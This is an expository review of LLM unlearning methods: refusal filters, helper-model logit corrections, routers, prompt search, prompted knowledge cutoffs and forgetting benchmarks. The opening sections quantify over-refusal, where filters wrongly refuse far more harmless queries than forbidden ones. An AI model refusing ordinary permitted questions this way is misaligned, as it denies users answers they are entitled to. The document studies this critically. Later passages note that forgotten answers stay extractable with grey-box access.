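ICCU would correctly refuse 960 biosecurity questions and wrongly refuse 33,000 other questions, so only about one refusal in 35 would be right. For DRAGON, it would be about one in ten. Most of ICCU's refusals would be wrong because harmless questions are so common that even its false-refusal rate of 3.3% produces more wrong refusals than there are forbidden questions. ICCU would need a false-refusal rate of about 0.1% for half of its refusals to be right. If forbidden questions made up 1% of all queries, nearly a quarter of its refusals would be right, though it would also miss 400 forbidden questions.

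These rates may not carry over to a real product. ICCU might do better on ordinary traffic, because some MMLU questions are about virology or computer security and are easier to confuse with WMDP than a request for a recipe. DRAGON's results suggest that false refusals could instead be more common. Its detector wrongly refused fewer than 1% of MMLU questions, but Wang, Liu and colleagues had used some MMLU questions as harmless examples when training it. On other harmless text, it flagged 2.5% of questions from TruthfulQA, 5% of a sample of everyday instructions and 11% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, a rate that would mean 110,000 wrong refusals per million queries.

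An operator can reduce wrongful refusals by accepting more missed questions, or the reverse. Raising DRAGON's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 halves the wrongful refusals to about 4,400 but triples the missed biosecurity questions from 11 to 34. The lower threshold therefore produces about 190 extra wrongful refusals for each extra biosecurity question it catches. That could be justified to protect weapons knowledge, where a single answer may do serious harm. A publisher who wants a chatbot to stop reciting a novel would probably choose the higher threshold.

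Missed questions are also spread unevenly. ICCU's judge always outputs its most likely word, so a question that gets past the filter once will normally get past it every time it is asked in the same words. If that question asks for someone's birthplace, that person has no protection against anyone who words it that way, however well the filter performs on average.

A false alarm does less harm if the system responds with something milder than a refusal. DRAGON still sends a flagged question to the main model, which could in principle detect the false alarm and answer the question, while ICCU returns a fixed refusal.

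Both kinds of error could grow with the list. In the test with 100 authors, false refusals rose from 2% to 5%, equivalent to 30,000 more wrongly refused queries per million. Ordinary traffic would see a smaller increase, because the test questions were about very similar invented authors. The rate for a list of 10,000 people is unknown. Wang, Liu and colleagues write that scaling to millions of rules "remains an open challenge", and suggest storing only representative examples and training the detector on larger sets of rules. Storing fewer examples would make the search faster, but each example would have to represent more people, making it harder to tell someone on the list from someone who resembles them.

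## Can small helper models or learned prompts do better than written instructions?

A list of things to forget grows with every request, and a filter has to compare each question with the names or rules it stores. An operator can instead train a small model on the forget set. The small model stays the same size as the forget set grows, so the compute needed for each query no longer depends on the number of items to forget. Some methods use small models to change which words the large model picks, and others use them to decide which questions the large model answers.

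### Adding the difference between two small models

In offset unlearning, the method of Huang and colleagues, the operator starts with two identical copies of a small model, freezes one and trains the other to forget. For every candidate word, the system then computes

adjusted logit = large model's logit + *α* × (trained copy's logit − frozen copy's logit),

where *α* sets the strength of the correction. This is the same as multiplying the large model's probability for each word by

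(trained copy's probability / frozen copy's probability)^*α*

and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

One of TOFU's questions asks which genre the invented author Hina Ameen mainly writes in. The answer to be forgotten is geology. Suppose only three words could come next and *α* is 1. With made-up logits, the calculation would be:

| Next word | Large model | Frozen copy | Trained copy | Adjusted logit | Probability before | Probability after |
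|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| geology | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 + (1 − 4) = 2 | 84% | 11% |
| mythology | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 + (3 − 2) = 4 | 11% | 79% |
| history | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 + (2 − 2) = 2 | 4% | 11% |

If a question is unrelated to the forget set, the two copies should give nearly the same logits, so their difference is close to zero and the large model's answer stays the same.

The real system did answer "mythology" when *α* was 1. At 0.2 it still gave the correct answer, and at 2 and 5 it produced nonsense, probably because a large *α* magnifies accidental differences between the copies as well as the ones that matter for forgetting.

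Huang and colleagues apply the training objective to the combined output, so the trained copy learns the correction this particular large model needs. The large model's weights never change.

They tested the method on a 13-billion-weight Llama-2 model that had learned about all of TOFU's authors, aiming to make it forget 10 of them. For a fair comparison, they adjusted each method's learning rate until the model's answers about those 10 authors overlapped with the true answers roughly as much as a retrained model's did. The table gives the overlap in wording (ROUGE, multiplied by 100) for two of the four training objectives they tried. "Direct" means they fine-tuned the large model itself.

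| | 10 authors to forget | 190 authors to keep | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95.6 | 96.3 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Retrained model | 38.9 | 95.8 | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| Gradient ascent, direct | 38.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 80.2 |
| Gradient ascent, offset | 38.6 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| Relabelling, direct | 38.1 | 85.0 | 82.5 | 87.7 |
| Relabelling, offset | 36.3 | 72.4 | 78.7 | 86.9 |

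With gradient ascent, offset unlearning preserved much more knowledge of real authors (75.0 against 52.3) but did worse on the 190 invented authors it was supposed to keep (41.0 against 51.2). It did worse on these invented authors with all four objectives. The retained authors closely resemble the forgotten ones, so a correction learned on one group also affects the other.

Relabelling, which trains a model to reply that it doesn't have the information, preserved far more of the retained knowledge than gradient ascent did. With relabelling, direct fine-tuning beat the offset on all three kinds of retained knowledge. But the true answers about forgotten authors still scored above 91 out of 100 for probability, compared with 15 for the retrained model, so someone with grey-box access could still find them.

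The helpers weren't very small either. Each had 7 billion weights, so the two together were larger than the model they corrected, and the system needed about twice the computation for every word. The extra computation is proportionally smaller when the same helpers correct a larger model.

### Training the helper to remember

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) reversed the helper's task in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*. Their method, ULD, trains a helper model to remember the forget set and to rate all words about equally on anything else. It then subtracts *α* times the helper's logits from the large model's. If the system has to forget Isaac Newton, the helper strongly predicts "physicist" after "Isaac Newton was a famous", and the subtraction makes that word less likely. After "Aristotle was a famous", the helper rates all words about equally, so the subtraction barely changes the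 large model's predictions.

A small forget set is easier to learn than everything the large model should keep. On TOFU, ULD left the large model's utility unchanged at 0.62, and its forget quality passed the 0.05 threshold when it had to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. But without paraphrases of the forget set in the training data, forget quality for 20 authors fell from 0.52 to practically zero. As published, ULD needs access to the large model's weights, because Ji and colleagues built the assistant from the first 8 of the large model's 32 layers.

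A version with two helpers comes from finance. An analyst who tests a trading strategy on data from 2015 can't trust a model that has read about 2016, a problem known as look-ahead bias. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy, December 2025) proposed fine-tuning one small model on what the large model should forget and another on what it should keep. The system subtracts the first helper's logits from the second's, multiplies the difference by *α*, and adds the result to the large model's logits. The formula is almost the same as in offset unlearning, but each helper is trained separately in the ordinary way, without a forgetting objective or the large model's logits. A second version bans the *k* words on which the helpers disagree most.

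They tried this on company mergers with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and two 4-billion-parameter helpers. The prompt named a company and a year and asked which firms the company might consider buying. With the helpers, the model much less often named the firm that the company actually bought. Its MMLU score fell only from 77.9% to 77.6% with the addition formula and to 75.1% with the ban.

Merchant and Levy's choice of mergers helped, since they started with 294 deals and used only 41, which the large model could usually recall and the small one usually couldn't. They explain that fine-tuning changes a helper's logits less if it can already recall the deal, so famous facts, which small models tend to recall too, may be harder to remove this way. Differences in format can also spoil the correction. If the large model is about to write a company's name after "1." but a helper would write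 a ticker symbol, the difference between the helpers is mostly noise at that point.

### Later tests of the helper methods

*Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) extended the work and compared it with both earlier methods. The task was to make an 8-billion-weight Llama model forget 20 TOFU authors with the help of two 1-billion-weight models. Higher scores in this table are better. "Forgetting" measures how little the model still knows about the 20 authors, "privacy" falls if the model forgets too much or too little, and a utility of 1.00 equals the untouched model's.

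| Method | Overall | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Two helpers, addition | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Two helpers, ban on 20 words | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| ULD | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Offset unlearning | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

The ban has the highest overall score, even higher than the retrained model's, because it removes more than retraining would. If the aim is to imitate the retrained model, addition does better because it comes close to that model on all three measures.

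Offset unlearning nearly destroyed the model's usefulness in this test. Ji and colleagues also got poor results from it, including a utility of 0 for 10 authors with two of the three objectives they tried. Both groups were promoting rival methods, but the original experiment already showed large losses on retained authors, so the weakness is probably real. ULD's results are mixed, since its utility was 0.42 in this test, far from the perfect preservation Ji and colleagues reported.

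The two-helper method has its own weaknesses. On TOFU, Merchant and Levy used one helper trained on every author and another trained on every author except the 20 to forget. Few operators have such a complete record of what a model should keep. The overall score also depends on *α*, and was 0.59 at *α* = 1 and 0.78 at *α* = 1.5. On MUSE, a benchmark based on news articles, Merchant and Levy chose the setting whose results were closest to a retrained model's. An operator has no retrained model to compare with and would have to choose *α* some other way.

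The helpers also work best when they come from the same family as the large model. Merchant and Levy tried helpers from three other families and describe the results as close to the original ones. On TOFU, however, the six combinations they list scored between 0.44 and 0.59, below plain gradient ascent. Someone who rents a closed model may not be able to get a small model from the same family.

### Larger and repeated requests

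In both papers, Merchant and Levy ran tests on MUSE with increasingly large forget sets and with several forget sets in a row. After each step, they measured how far the system was from a retrained model on the material to keep and on the first forget set. Checking the first forget set was sensible because further training could make a helper lose what it had learned about earlier requests, and the large model would then start revealing the material they covered.

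The 2025 paper states that the method preserves utility better than earlier ones as requests accumulate. The 2026 paper makes a more modest claim. The two-helper method held up well, but so did nearly all the methods that change the weights. Only gradient difference clearly fell behind, and the rest were within the margin of error of one another. The tests are good evidence that the method copes with growing forget sets on this benchmark, but they don't show that it copes better than fine-tuning.

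Running two helper models alongside a large model increases computation by a fraction of about 2*n*/*N*, where *N* is the number of weights in the large model and *n* is the number in each helper. Two helpers of 1 billion weights each therefore add 20% to the computation of a 10-billion-weight model, regardless of the size of the forget set. With the helpers running in parallel on separate processors, Merchant and Levy measured a delay of less than 0.1% in most configurations.

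They also tried helpers that are little more than tables of how often one word follows two others. These helpers need very little computation and worked well against word-for-word copying, but they failed almost completely on TOFU, which has longer and more complex questions. They might be enough for a publisher who only wants to stop a chatbot from reciting a novel.

### When the provider hides the logits

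All these methods need the large model's logits and control over the choice of each word. An API that returns finished text offers neither. A short list of the most likely words wouldn't be enough either, because it might not include the word that the correction should promote.

Huang and colleagues noted in 2024 that providers had begun to restrict access to the logits of models such as GPT-4. One of Merchant and Levy's experiments needed word probabilities from a judge model, and they had to use the older GPT-4o-mini because newer closed models such as GPT-5-nano don't provide them. For many commercial models, then, only the provider can use offset unlearning or similar methods, and the provider could change the weights instead.

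### Choosing which model answers

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CBD*, use two small models without needing anything from the large one except text. CBD, short for "controlled behavioral divergence", works like a filter, but it detects forbidden questions by how differently two models react to them:

1. The operator takes two copies of a small model that has never trained on the forget set. One, the reference model, stays frozen.
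2. The other, the probe, learns to predict the answers in the forget set. A second training objective keeps its predictions close to the reference model's on retained questions.
3. When a question arrives, both models process it, and the system measures how much their predictions differ.
4. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the reference model answers the question. Otherwise the large model does.

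The relevance score is the average, over a set of word positions, of

½ × [KL(reference, probe) + KL(probe, reference)],

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is 0 if the two models predict exactly the same thing. Xie and colleagues set the threshold by trying different values on sample questions from both groups.

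The main difficulty is separating questions to be forgotten from similar questions to be kept. In TOFU, one question to be forgotten is whether any of Adib Jarrah's works have "been adapted into films or series", and one to be kept is the same question about Femi Oluwatoyin. If the probe simply learns the answer about Jarrah, it also learns how to respond to questions about film adaptations, so its predictions change for Oluwatoyin too.

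Xie and colleagues first tried to forbid any change to the probe that would affect retained questions. But the two groups of questions have so much in common that this also blocked most of the changes needed to recognise the forgotten ones. Their final version favours changes that have a large effect on forgotten questions relative to their effect on retained ones. Before training, it computes how each sample question would change the probe's weights. It then finds the combinations of weights with the highest ratio and trains the probe only along those. In the example, the ratio is high for a change tied to the name Adib Jarrah and low for one tied to film adaptations.

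This made a big difference as the forget set grew. In the table, an AUC of 0.5 is again no better than chance:

| Authors to forget | AUC, first version | AUC, final version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.956 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.582 | 0.987 |
| 20 | 0.478 | 0.960 |

The final version still loses a little accuracy with each increase, and 20 authors is a short list.

With 20 authors to forget, CBD scored 74.90 out of 100 on utility, compared with 75.37 for the untouched model and 65.36 for the best competing method. On WMDP, CBD lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 50.95% to 25.68%, almost exactly the level of guessing. The model's MMLU accuracy also fell, from 59.01% to 52.67%.

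However, none of the eleven methods that Xie and colleagues compared with CBD works with text alone. Nine change the weights, and two, ULD and offset unlearning, use logits. The experiment therefore leaves out the obvious competitors, namely ICUL, ICCU and every other prompt or filter that a customer with API-only access could use instead.

CBD looks less impressive next to those other methods. With 20 authors to forget, it caught 93% of the forbidden questions and misrouted 3% of the others. ICCU caught 92.5% on the same task with 0.6% false refusals, and a plain search for the authors' names caught about as many with no false refusals. On the hazardous-knowledge task, CBD's loss of 6.3 points on MMLU comes entirely from harmless questions that went to the small model. If that model only guesses on MMLU, the router must have misdirected about 19% of the harmless questions, compared with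 3.3% false refusals for ICCU. The experiments used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to prefer CBD to a good filter.

Unlike a refusal, misrouting a question gives the user an answer from a model with 1.1 billion weights, and the user may not know that a weaker model wrote it. The answer may also still contain the forgotten information, since Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the small model may have learned related facts in its own pretraining.

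### Searching for a prompt without gradients

An operator can also let a computer search for the best prompt. A learned prompt needn't consist of words, because models convert each token into a vector before processing it, and a search can adjust the numbers in that vector directly. Such a prompt has a fixed length, so it avoids the main drawback of a growing list.

*Black-Box Forgetting* (Kuwana, Shibata and colleagues, 2024) does not use gradients, which white-box methods rely on to tell how a small change to each parameter would affect the result. It uses CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each possible class, and searches for a prompt that would stop CLIP from recognising 40% of the classes. The search rewards correct answers on images of classes to keep, and equal confidence in every class on images of classes to forget. If it only penalised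 the answer "dog", the model might label every dog a cat, and that pattern would reveal which class it was supposed to forget.

In each round, the search method, CMA-ES, draws 20 candidate prompts at random from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. After 400 rounds, it has tried 8,000 prompts.

This becomes difficult when a prompt contains many numbers. Each trial yields a single score, and the search must infer from these scores which numbers to change and in which direction. A prompt of four 512-number vectors has 2,048 numbers. CMA-ES also estimates how every pair of numbers should vary together, so it has to learn about 2.1 million quantities from 20 scores per round. Kuwana and colleagues note that its performance typically suffers once there are about ten or more numbers.

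They therefore searched over far fewer numbers and used a fixed random formula to expand them into full vectors. For the four-vector prompt, they used 20 numbers shared by all the vectors and 5 more for each one, or 40 in total, and searched for each group separately. Sharing numbers greatly improved forgetting. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the model misclassified 96.1% of the images it was meant to forget, compared with 58.6% when each vector had its own separate numbers.

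| Image set | Errors on forgotten classes | Accuracy on kept classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.4% → 96.1% | 89.1% → 94.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.2% → 93.4% | 65.0% → 71.5% |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 46.2% → 89.3% | 46.4% → 44.8% |
| ImageNet-1k | 30.8% → 94.8% | 65.1% → 63.9% |

The aim was to make answers about forgotten classes look random, but neither result matched chance. On CIFAR-10, the model was wrong more often than the 90% expected from guessing among ten classes, so it was avoiding the right answer. On CIFAR-100, it was wrong less often than the 99% expected from guessing among 100 classes, so it still recognised some of what it should have forgotten.

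When Kuwana and colleagues varied the number of classes to forget from one to nine on CIFAR-10, the error rate stayed between 92% and 100%. But dropping a category such as "dog" is much easier to define than forgetting a person's biography, and they don't claim to remove the influence of particular training images. Their method also needs access to the prompt's vectors and to the model's confidence in each class, so a customer who can only send and receive text could not use it.

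### What these methods need that a prompt does not

An operator can add a line to a system prompt in a minute. The methods in this section all require training or a long search, and a new unlearning request usually means repeating some of that work. Xie and colleagues needed only about three minutes on a single graphics card to prepare CBD, but they did not test a series of requests.

They also need examples of what to keep, which are hard to supply for a real product because they have to represent everything users might ask. TOFU's retain set is just a fixed list of invented authors. Xie and colleagues used 1,200 retained samples to prepare CBD for the WMDP test. A threshold that works on such a sample may fail on other questions, as happened with DRAGON's detector on SimpleQA.

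With a helper trained to forget, as in offset unlearning, the operator doesn't have to store the list of sensitive records that ICUL needs. But in ULD, CBD and the two-helper method, one helper learns the forget set, so the operator keeps a small model that specialises in the material someone wanted deleted. Anyone who stole that model might be able to extract the material more easily than from the large model.

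Finally, every query has to go through the helpers. Xie and colleagues state this as an assumption of CBD, because the large model retains all its knowledge and will answer anyone who queries it directly. A company that rents a model can route its own product's queries through the helpers, but not those of the provider's other customers. Any other application at the company that calls the model needs the same protection. A system prompt has this limitation too, but copying a paragraph into another application is much easier than running two extra models beside it.

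## Why does the same instruction work on one question and fail on another?

An analyst who wants a model to know nothing about events after 2015 could run Merchant and Levy's helper models beside it, but it would be much easier to tell the model that it is still 2015. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well this instruction works. They call it a prompted knowledge cutoff.

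A cutoff date avoids the growing list that makes in-context unlearning hard to scale, because one sentence covers everything that happened after that date. But the sentence doesn't name the facts it covers, so for every question the model has to determine whether the answer it learned depends on a later event.

### Telling a model that it is 2018

Gao and colleagues wrote two versions of the instruction. Both state that the model's memory ends on 31 December of the year before the cutoff, and that it must assume it never learned anything later, however obvious it seems. Both also ask for a bare answer with no explanation. They tried them on DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o with three sets of questions:

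| Set | Items | Example | Cutoff | Real answer | Answer under the cutoff | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 675 | Can women compete in Olympic shooting? | 1956 | Yes | No | 82.5% |
| Word meanings | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean? | About 2010 | A video platform | The sound of a clock | 70.0% |
| Counterfactual | 689 | In what year were the Tokyo Olympics held? | 2018 | 2021 | 2020 | 19.2% |

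The organisers planned the Tokyo Games for 2020 and postponed them to 2021 because of COVID-19, so a model that knew nothing after 2017 would answer 2020. To give that answer, the tested model has to notice that the date it remembers is a result of the pandemic, place the pandemic after the cutoff, and go back to the original plan. The question doesn't mention any of this. The model can't simply reject answers later than 2018, because 2020 and 2021 both are, so it has to judge when people could have known each answer.

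A direct question, such as whether there has been a COVID-19 pandemic, names the event the model must suppress, so the model only has to compare the event's date with the cutoff. It could therefore deny knowledge of COVID-19 and still say the Tokyo Olympics took place in 2021.

Other counterfactual questions have the same structure. Whether EU citizens could work freely in Britain in 2021 depends on the Brexit referendum, and Nvidia's share price in 2023 depends on the boom in generative AI. A filter like ICCU handled paraphrases and most translations well, but it would probably struggle with these questions, because a question about the Olympics is not a rewording of one about a pandemic.

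Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering, did much better on the counterfactual set. The ranges cover the two versions of the instruction:

| Model | Factual | Word meanings | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.4–81.6% | 57.1–57.8% | 12.5–15.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1–84.6% | 66.7% | 70.1–72.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5–86.5% | 69.3–74.6% | 14.4–20.1% |
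| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 88.7–89.9% | 56.8–61.7% | 47.8–53.3% |

DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as V3, so the two should know roughly the same facts. R1 did much better than V3 on the counterfactual set, which supports the explanation that those questions require tracing consequences. Reasoning made only a small difference on the factual set, where there is little to trace.

Gao and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the failures. Some training text has no dates, so a model may not have learned when a fact became public, and developers may never have trained their models to follow cutoff instructions. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) adds that producing an answer and checking whether anyone could have known it at the cutoff are different skills. The paper's method trains models to do the checking, but a customer with API-only access can't do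 that training. The paper also reports that how well a model follows a cutoff depends on the cutoff's wording and its position in the prompt.

### The same gap without a cutoff date

The difference between direct and indirect questions also appears in other experiments. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested models on multi-step problems that required combining new information in the prompt with their own knowledge. The models often ignored the new information and relied only on what they had learned in training. Simple fine-tuning was a poor remedy because it often damaged that stored knowledge.

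In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had newer models play survey respondents who, according to the prompt, had never heard of a particular product, ingredient or organisation. When asked directly whether they knew it, the respondents never said yes in 96 questions on each of two models. The researchers then asked for ratings from 1 to 7 of obscure real items with a good reputation and invented ones with similar names, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb". Across five GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models, the real items scored 0.32 points higher on average, although the respondents supposedly knew nothing about either. The names weren't perfectly matched, so their sound may explain part of the difference.

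An instruction that doesn't specify which facts to ignore can fail almost completely. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compared real pupils with six models told to answer as Norwegian fifth-graders. The pupils averaged 69%, and the models averaged between 96% and 98%. To imitate the pupils well, a model would have to work out which questions a typical ten-year-old gets wrong, whereas a cutoff date at least gives it a rule to apply. But cutoff dates also work unevenly: *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that they had much more effect on business forecasts than on geopolitical ones.

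### What the success rates count

The factual set consists of yes-or-no questions whose correct answers changed at the cutoff, and an instruction succeeds if the model reverses its answer. A model that guessed would succeed half the time, and one that reversed its answer whenever it saw a cutoff would succeed every time. The set has no control questions whose answers should stay the same, so the 82.5% may include some indiscriminate reversals.

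On the counterfactual set, any change of answer also counts as success. Gao and colleagues describe these questions as having two options, but the prompt they used to generate them asked for four. Random guessing would change the answer 50% of the time with two options and 75% with four. The observed rate of 19.2% is far below both, so the models mostly kept giving the real outcome rather than being confused by the instruction.

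The word-meaning test has the most lenient measure. It converts the model's answer and the two dictionary meanings into vectors, and then computes how close the answer is to the older meaning:

closeness = cos(answer, old) / [cos(answer, old) + cos(answer, new)],

where cos measures the similarity of two vectors. The instruction succeeds if closeness is higher with the cutoff than without it, by any amount. Suppose that a model's ordinary definition of "TikTok" has a similarity of 0.20 to the sound of a clock and 0.80 to the video platform, which gives a closeness of 0.20. With a cutoff of 2010, the model words its definition differently and the similarities become 0.22 and 0.78. Closeness rises to 0.22, so the instruction has succeeded, even though the model is still describing the video platform. Random rewording would move the answer in the right direction about half the time, so 70.0%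 is weaker evidence of forgetting than it seems.

Some of the expected answers are also wrong. One item gives "yes" as the real answer to whether Greenland is part of the European Economic Community, which it left in 1985. Another asks who hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations, with a cutoff of 2010, and expects "Morocco". African football's governing body didn't choose Morocco until 2011, so a model that had forgotten everything after 2009 could only guess. A few mistakes like these don't change the overall pattern, but they show how hard it is to specify what a model with an earlier cutoff would answer.

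### Having the model restate the cutoff

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved the results by having the model write a sentence or two before answering. In self-recall, the model writes down its cutoff, for instance that it only has information from before 2005. In question-recall, it writes a short overview of the subject, with dates. The combined prompt asks for self-recall first, then question-recall.

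They also used a stricter measure for the counterfactual questions, which had four options. The model had to choose the answer expected under the cutoff, and not just any answer other than the real one. To make sure that the models had something to suppress, they removed every factual and counterfactual question that any of their three models got wrong without a cutoff. On this measure, success on the counterfactual set was:

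| Prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff only | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| Cutoff, then "think step by step" | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| Self-recall | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| Question-recall | 43.6% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| Both | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

The combined prompt raised success by 9 to 20 percentage points. These are substantial gains for two extra sentences, and the method requires only API access. The prompt's effect on other questions was less consistent. On the factual set, success rose by about 10 points for GPT-4o and 12 for Llama, but fell by 2 for gpt-oss-120b. On word meanings, the largest gain was about 4 points.

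With self-recall, GPT-4o avoided the real outcome on 77.2% of the counterfactual questions but met the stricter test of choosing the expected answer on 64.6%. In about one in six of its apparent successes, it therefore chose a different wrong answer.

Asking GPT-4o to think step by step halved its success, even though reasoning models do well. Asai and colleagues suggest that spelling out the steps leads a model to retrieve facts from after the cutoff. In one example with a cutoff of 2005, the model has to say when YouTube launched its Partner Program. It reasons that the launch was in 2007, and then chooses 2007. Developers train reasoning models to check and revise their steps, so these models may be better at detecting that a retrieved fact is too recent. The extra instruction barely affected gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, which fits this explanation.

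The new results also raise doubts about the size of the original gap. With the same cutoff instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14.4% of the counterfactual questions in the first experiment and 56.7% in the second. Removing questions could explain this increase only if about three quarters of them were removed, so something else probably changed too, such as the version of GPT-4o or the exact wording. All three models in the second experiment still did better on factual questions than on counterfactual ones, but the difference was much smaller. GPT-4o scored 64.7% on the factual set, where guessing gives 50%, and 50.5% on the counterfactual set, where guessing gives 25%, so relative to guessing it did no worse on the counterfactual questions.

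### Correct answers that still leak

A model can give the expected answer even when its output contains information it should have forgotten. In one of several examples printed by Asai and colleagues, a model was given a cutoff of 2021 and asked whether El Salvador uses Bitcoin as legal tender. Reasoning step by step, the model first described the law that the country passed on 9 June 2021. It then wrote that it had no information about events after 2020 and answered "no", which the test counts as a success.

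Recall prompts produced subtler leaks. One overview stated that YouTube had no Partner Program as of 2004. The final answer, "never launched", was the expected one, but YouTube didn't exist in 2004, so its name wouldn't appear in the training data of a model with that cutoff. Another overview, for the term "flash mob" with a 2003 cutoff, described the first widely recognised flash mob, which took place that year. The model then gave the modern definition, including the role of social media.

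A product that shows users only the final answer could hide the overview, but the model would still have retrieved the forbidden fact. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts can't guarantee true forgetting.

They also built a larger test of direct questions, covering 900 wars, battles and other events from the thirteenth century onwards. Llama-3.3-70B had to say whether an event with a given name had ever occurred. The cutoff falls in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier, so the correct answer is always "no". With the cutoff instruction alone, the model answered correctly 72.0% of the time, ranging from 67.3% when the cutoff was the year of the event to 74.9% when it was nine years earlier. The combined recall prompt raised the average to 89.5%.

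Even when a question names exactly what the model should suppress, the model can therefore still give the true answer more than a quarter of the time. The improvement is harder to interpret, because a model that denied every event would score 100%. A control group of pre-cutoff events would show whether the recall prompts help the model judge dates or just make it more likely to say "no".

### Leaving a topic out of a summary

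Even when an operator names the forbidden material precisely, the results can vary between models and documents. Gallipoli and Cagliero (2025), in *In-Context Unlearning for Text Summarization using Large Language Models*, asked three models with about 3 billion weights each to summarise documents topic by topic and leave one topic out. The topic to leave out was health for news articles and job interviews for dialogues. This material was in the document being summarised, so the experiment tests whether a model can ignore something in its prompt, not whether it can suppress what it learned in training.

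Gallipoli and Cagliero compared a plain instruction with four prompts that added examples. The examples either avoided the forbidden topic, replaced its summary with a refusal, left that summary out, or mixed summaries that left it out with others that included it. On the news articles, the models summarised the permitted topics best without examples but were better at leaving out health with them. On the dialogues, they summarised the permitted topics best with examples but were better at leaving out job interviews without them. Gallipoli and Cagliero think the number of topics may explain this difference. The news articles covered only six, so examples could bias a model towards the topics shown. The dialogues covered more than 6,000, so examples gave the model useful practice with the general task but little information about job interviews.

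Even the best prompts often failed on the 99 test articles about health. With the plain instruction, health still appeared 52 times in Llama-3.2's summaries, 44 times in Qwen2.5's and 28 times in Phi-4-mini's. The best set of examples lowered the count to 42 for Llama and 39 for Qwen, but every set raised Phi's count to at least 40. Larger models would probably follow the instruction more often.

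The conclusion depends on the measure here too. Gallipoli and Cagliero also measured how much the models' summaries overlapped with reference summaries of the forbidden topic, and on that measure examples made Phi better at forgetting. But low overlap can also mean a summary is poor. Llama had the best forgetting scores and the worst scores on the topics it was supposed to keep.

Fine-tuning worked better for two of the models. Training the models to prefer some answers over others left only 4 mentions of health for Qwen and 6 for Phi, but 45 for Llama. Prompting was nearly ten times faster when training time was included. But each summary took three times as long with five examples in the prompt, so this advantage shrinks as the number of documents grows.

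### Forgetting something said earlier

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether a system can forget what someone told it in a conversation. In both, the information is outside the weights, either in the conversation itself or in a separate memory store. Their results show how reliably models respond to requests to forget, but not whether a prompt can suppress what a model learned in training.

*Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ICF-Bench, built from 2,000 conversations in which a model has to disregard some earlier information and use the rest. Models struggled when they had to disregard something, though they did well otherwise. Models that remembered conversations better were not correspondingly better at ignoring parts of them. The effect of longer conversations varied by scenario, so an operator can't assume that keeping conversations short will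 solve the problem.

The layout of the prompt can also affect whether a model withholds information. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) had models play characters who couldn't hear or understand something said near them. The prompt contained the speech and a note on what the character could perceive. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse, and a character who knows no Spanish then repeats this to a companion.

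Zhang measured leakage as the share of replies that mentioned the hidden fact, minus the share that mentioned a different fact from a parallel scene. The subtraction removes lucky guesses. Across 11 models with downloadable weights, leakage was 67 percentage points for speech in a foreign language and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear. Most of these models answered correctly when asked directly what the character could perceive, but didn't apply that answer when speaking as the character.

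Newer proprietary models did much better, with leakage of no more than 9 points for five of the six. But leakage could also depend on details unrelated to the secret. Gemma-4-31B's leakage rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data. For Qwen3.8-27B, changing only the description of the character raised it from 9 to 68. An operator who has tested an instruction with one template may therefore have to test it again after reorganising the prompt.

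The leak stopped when Zhang gave the model only what the character could observe. An operator can likewise leave out a retrieved document or an earlier message, but not something the model learned in training.

### Forgetting in an agent's memory

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, often keep facts about their users in a separate store. Deleting an entry from that store should be easier than changing weights. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested whether agents delete entries when users ask in ordinary language. Their benchmark, BEMULA, has 50 long conversations containing 135 requests to forget something. A matching version of each conversation leaves the requests out, so a system gets no credit for "forgetting" a fact it never stored.

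The tests covered six memory systems and a model that received the whole conversation, each with up to three underlying models. No combination passed more than 2 of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none. Passing is hard because the system has to withhold every requested fact, resist five attempts to extract each one, learn similar new facts and keep unrelated ones. Small failure rates therefore compound, as they do when a model has to follow a long list of rules.

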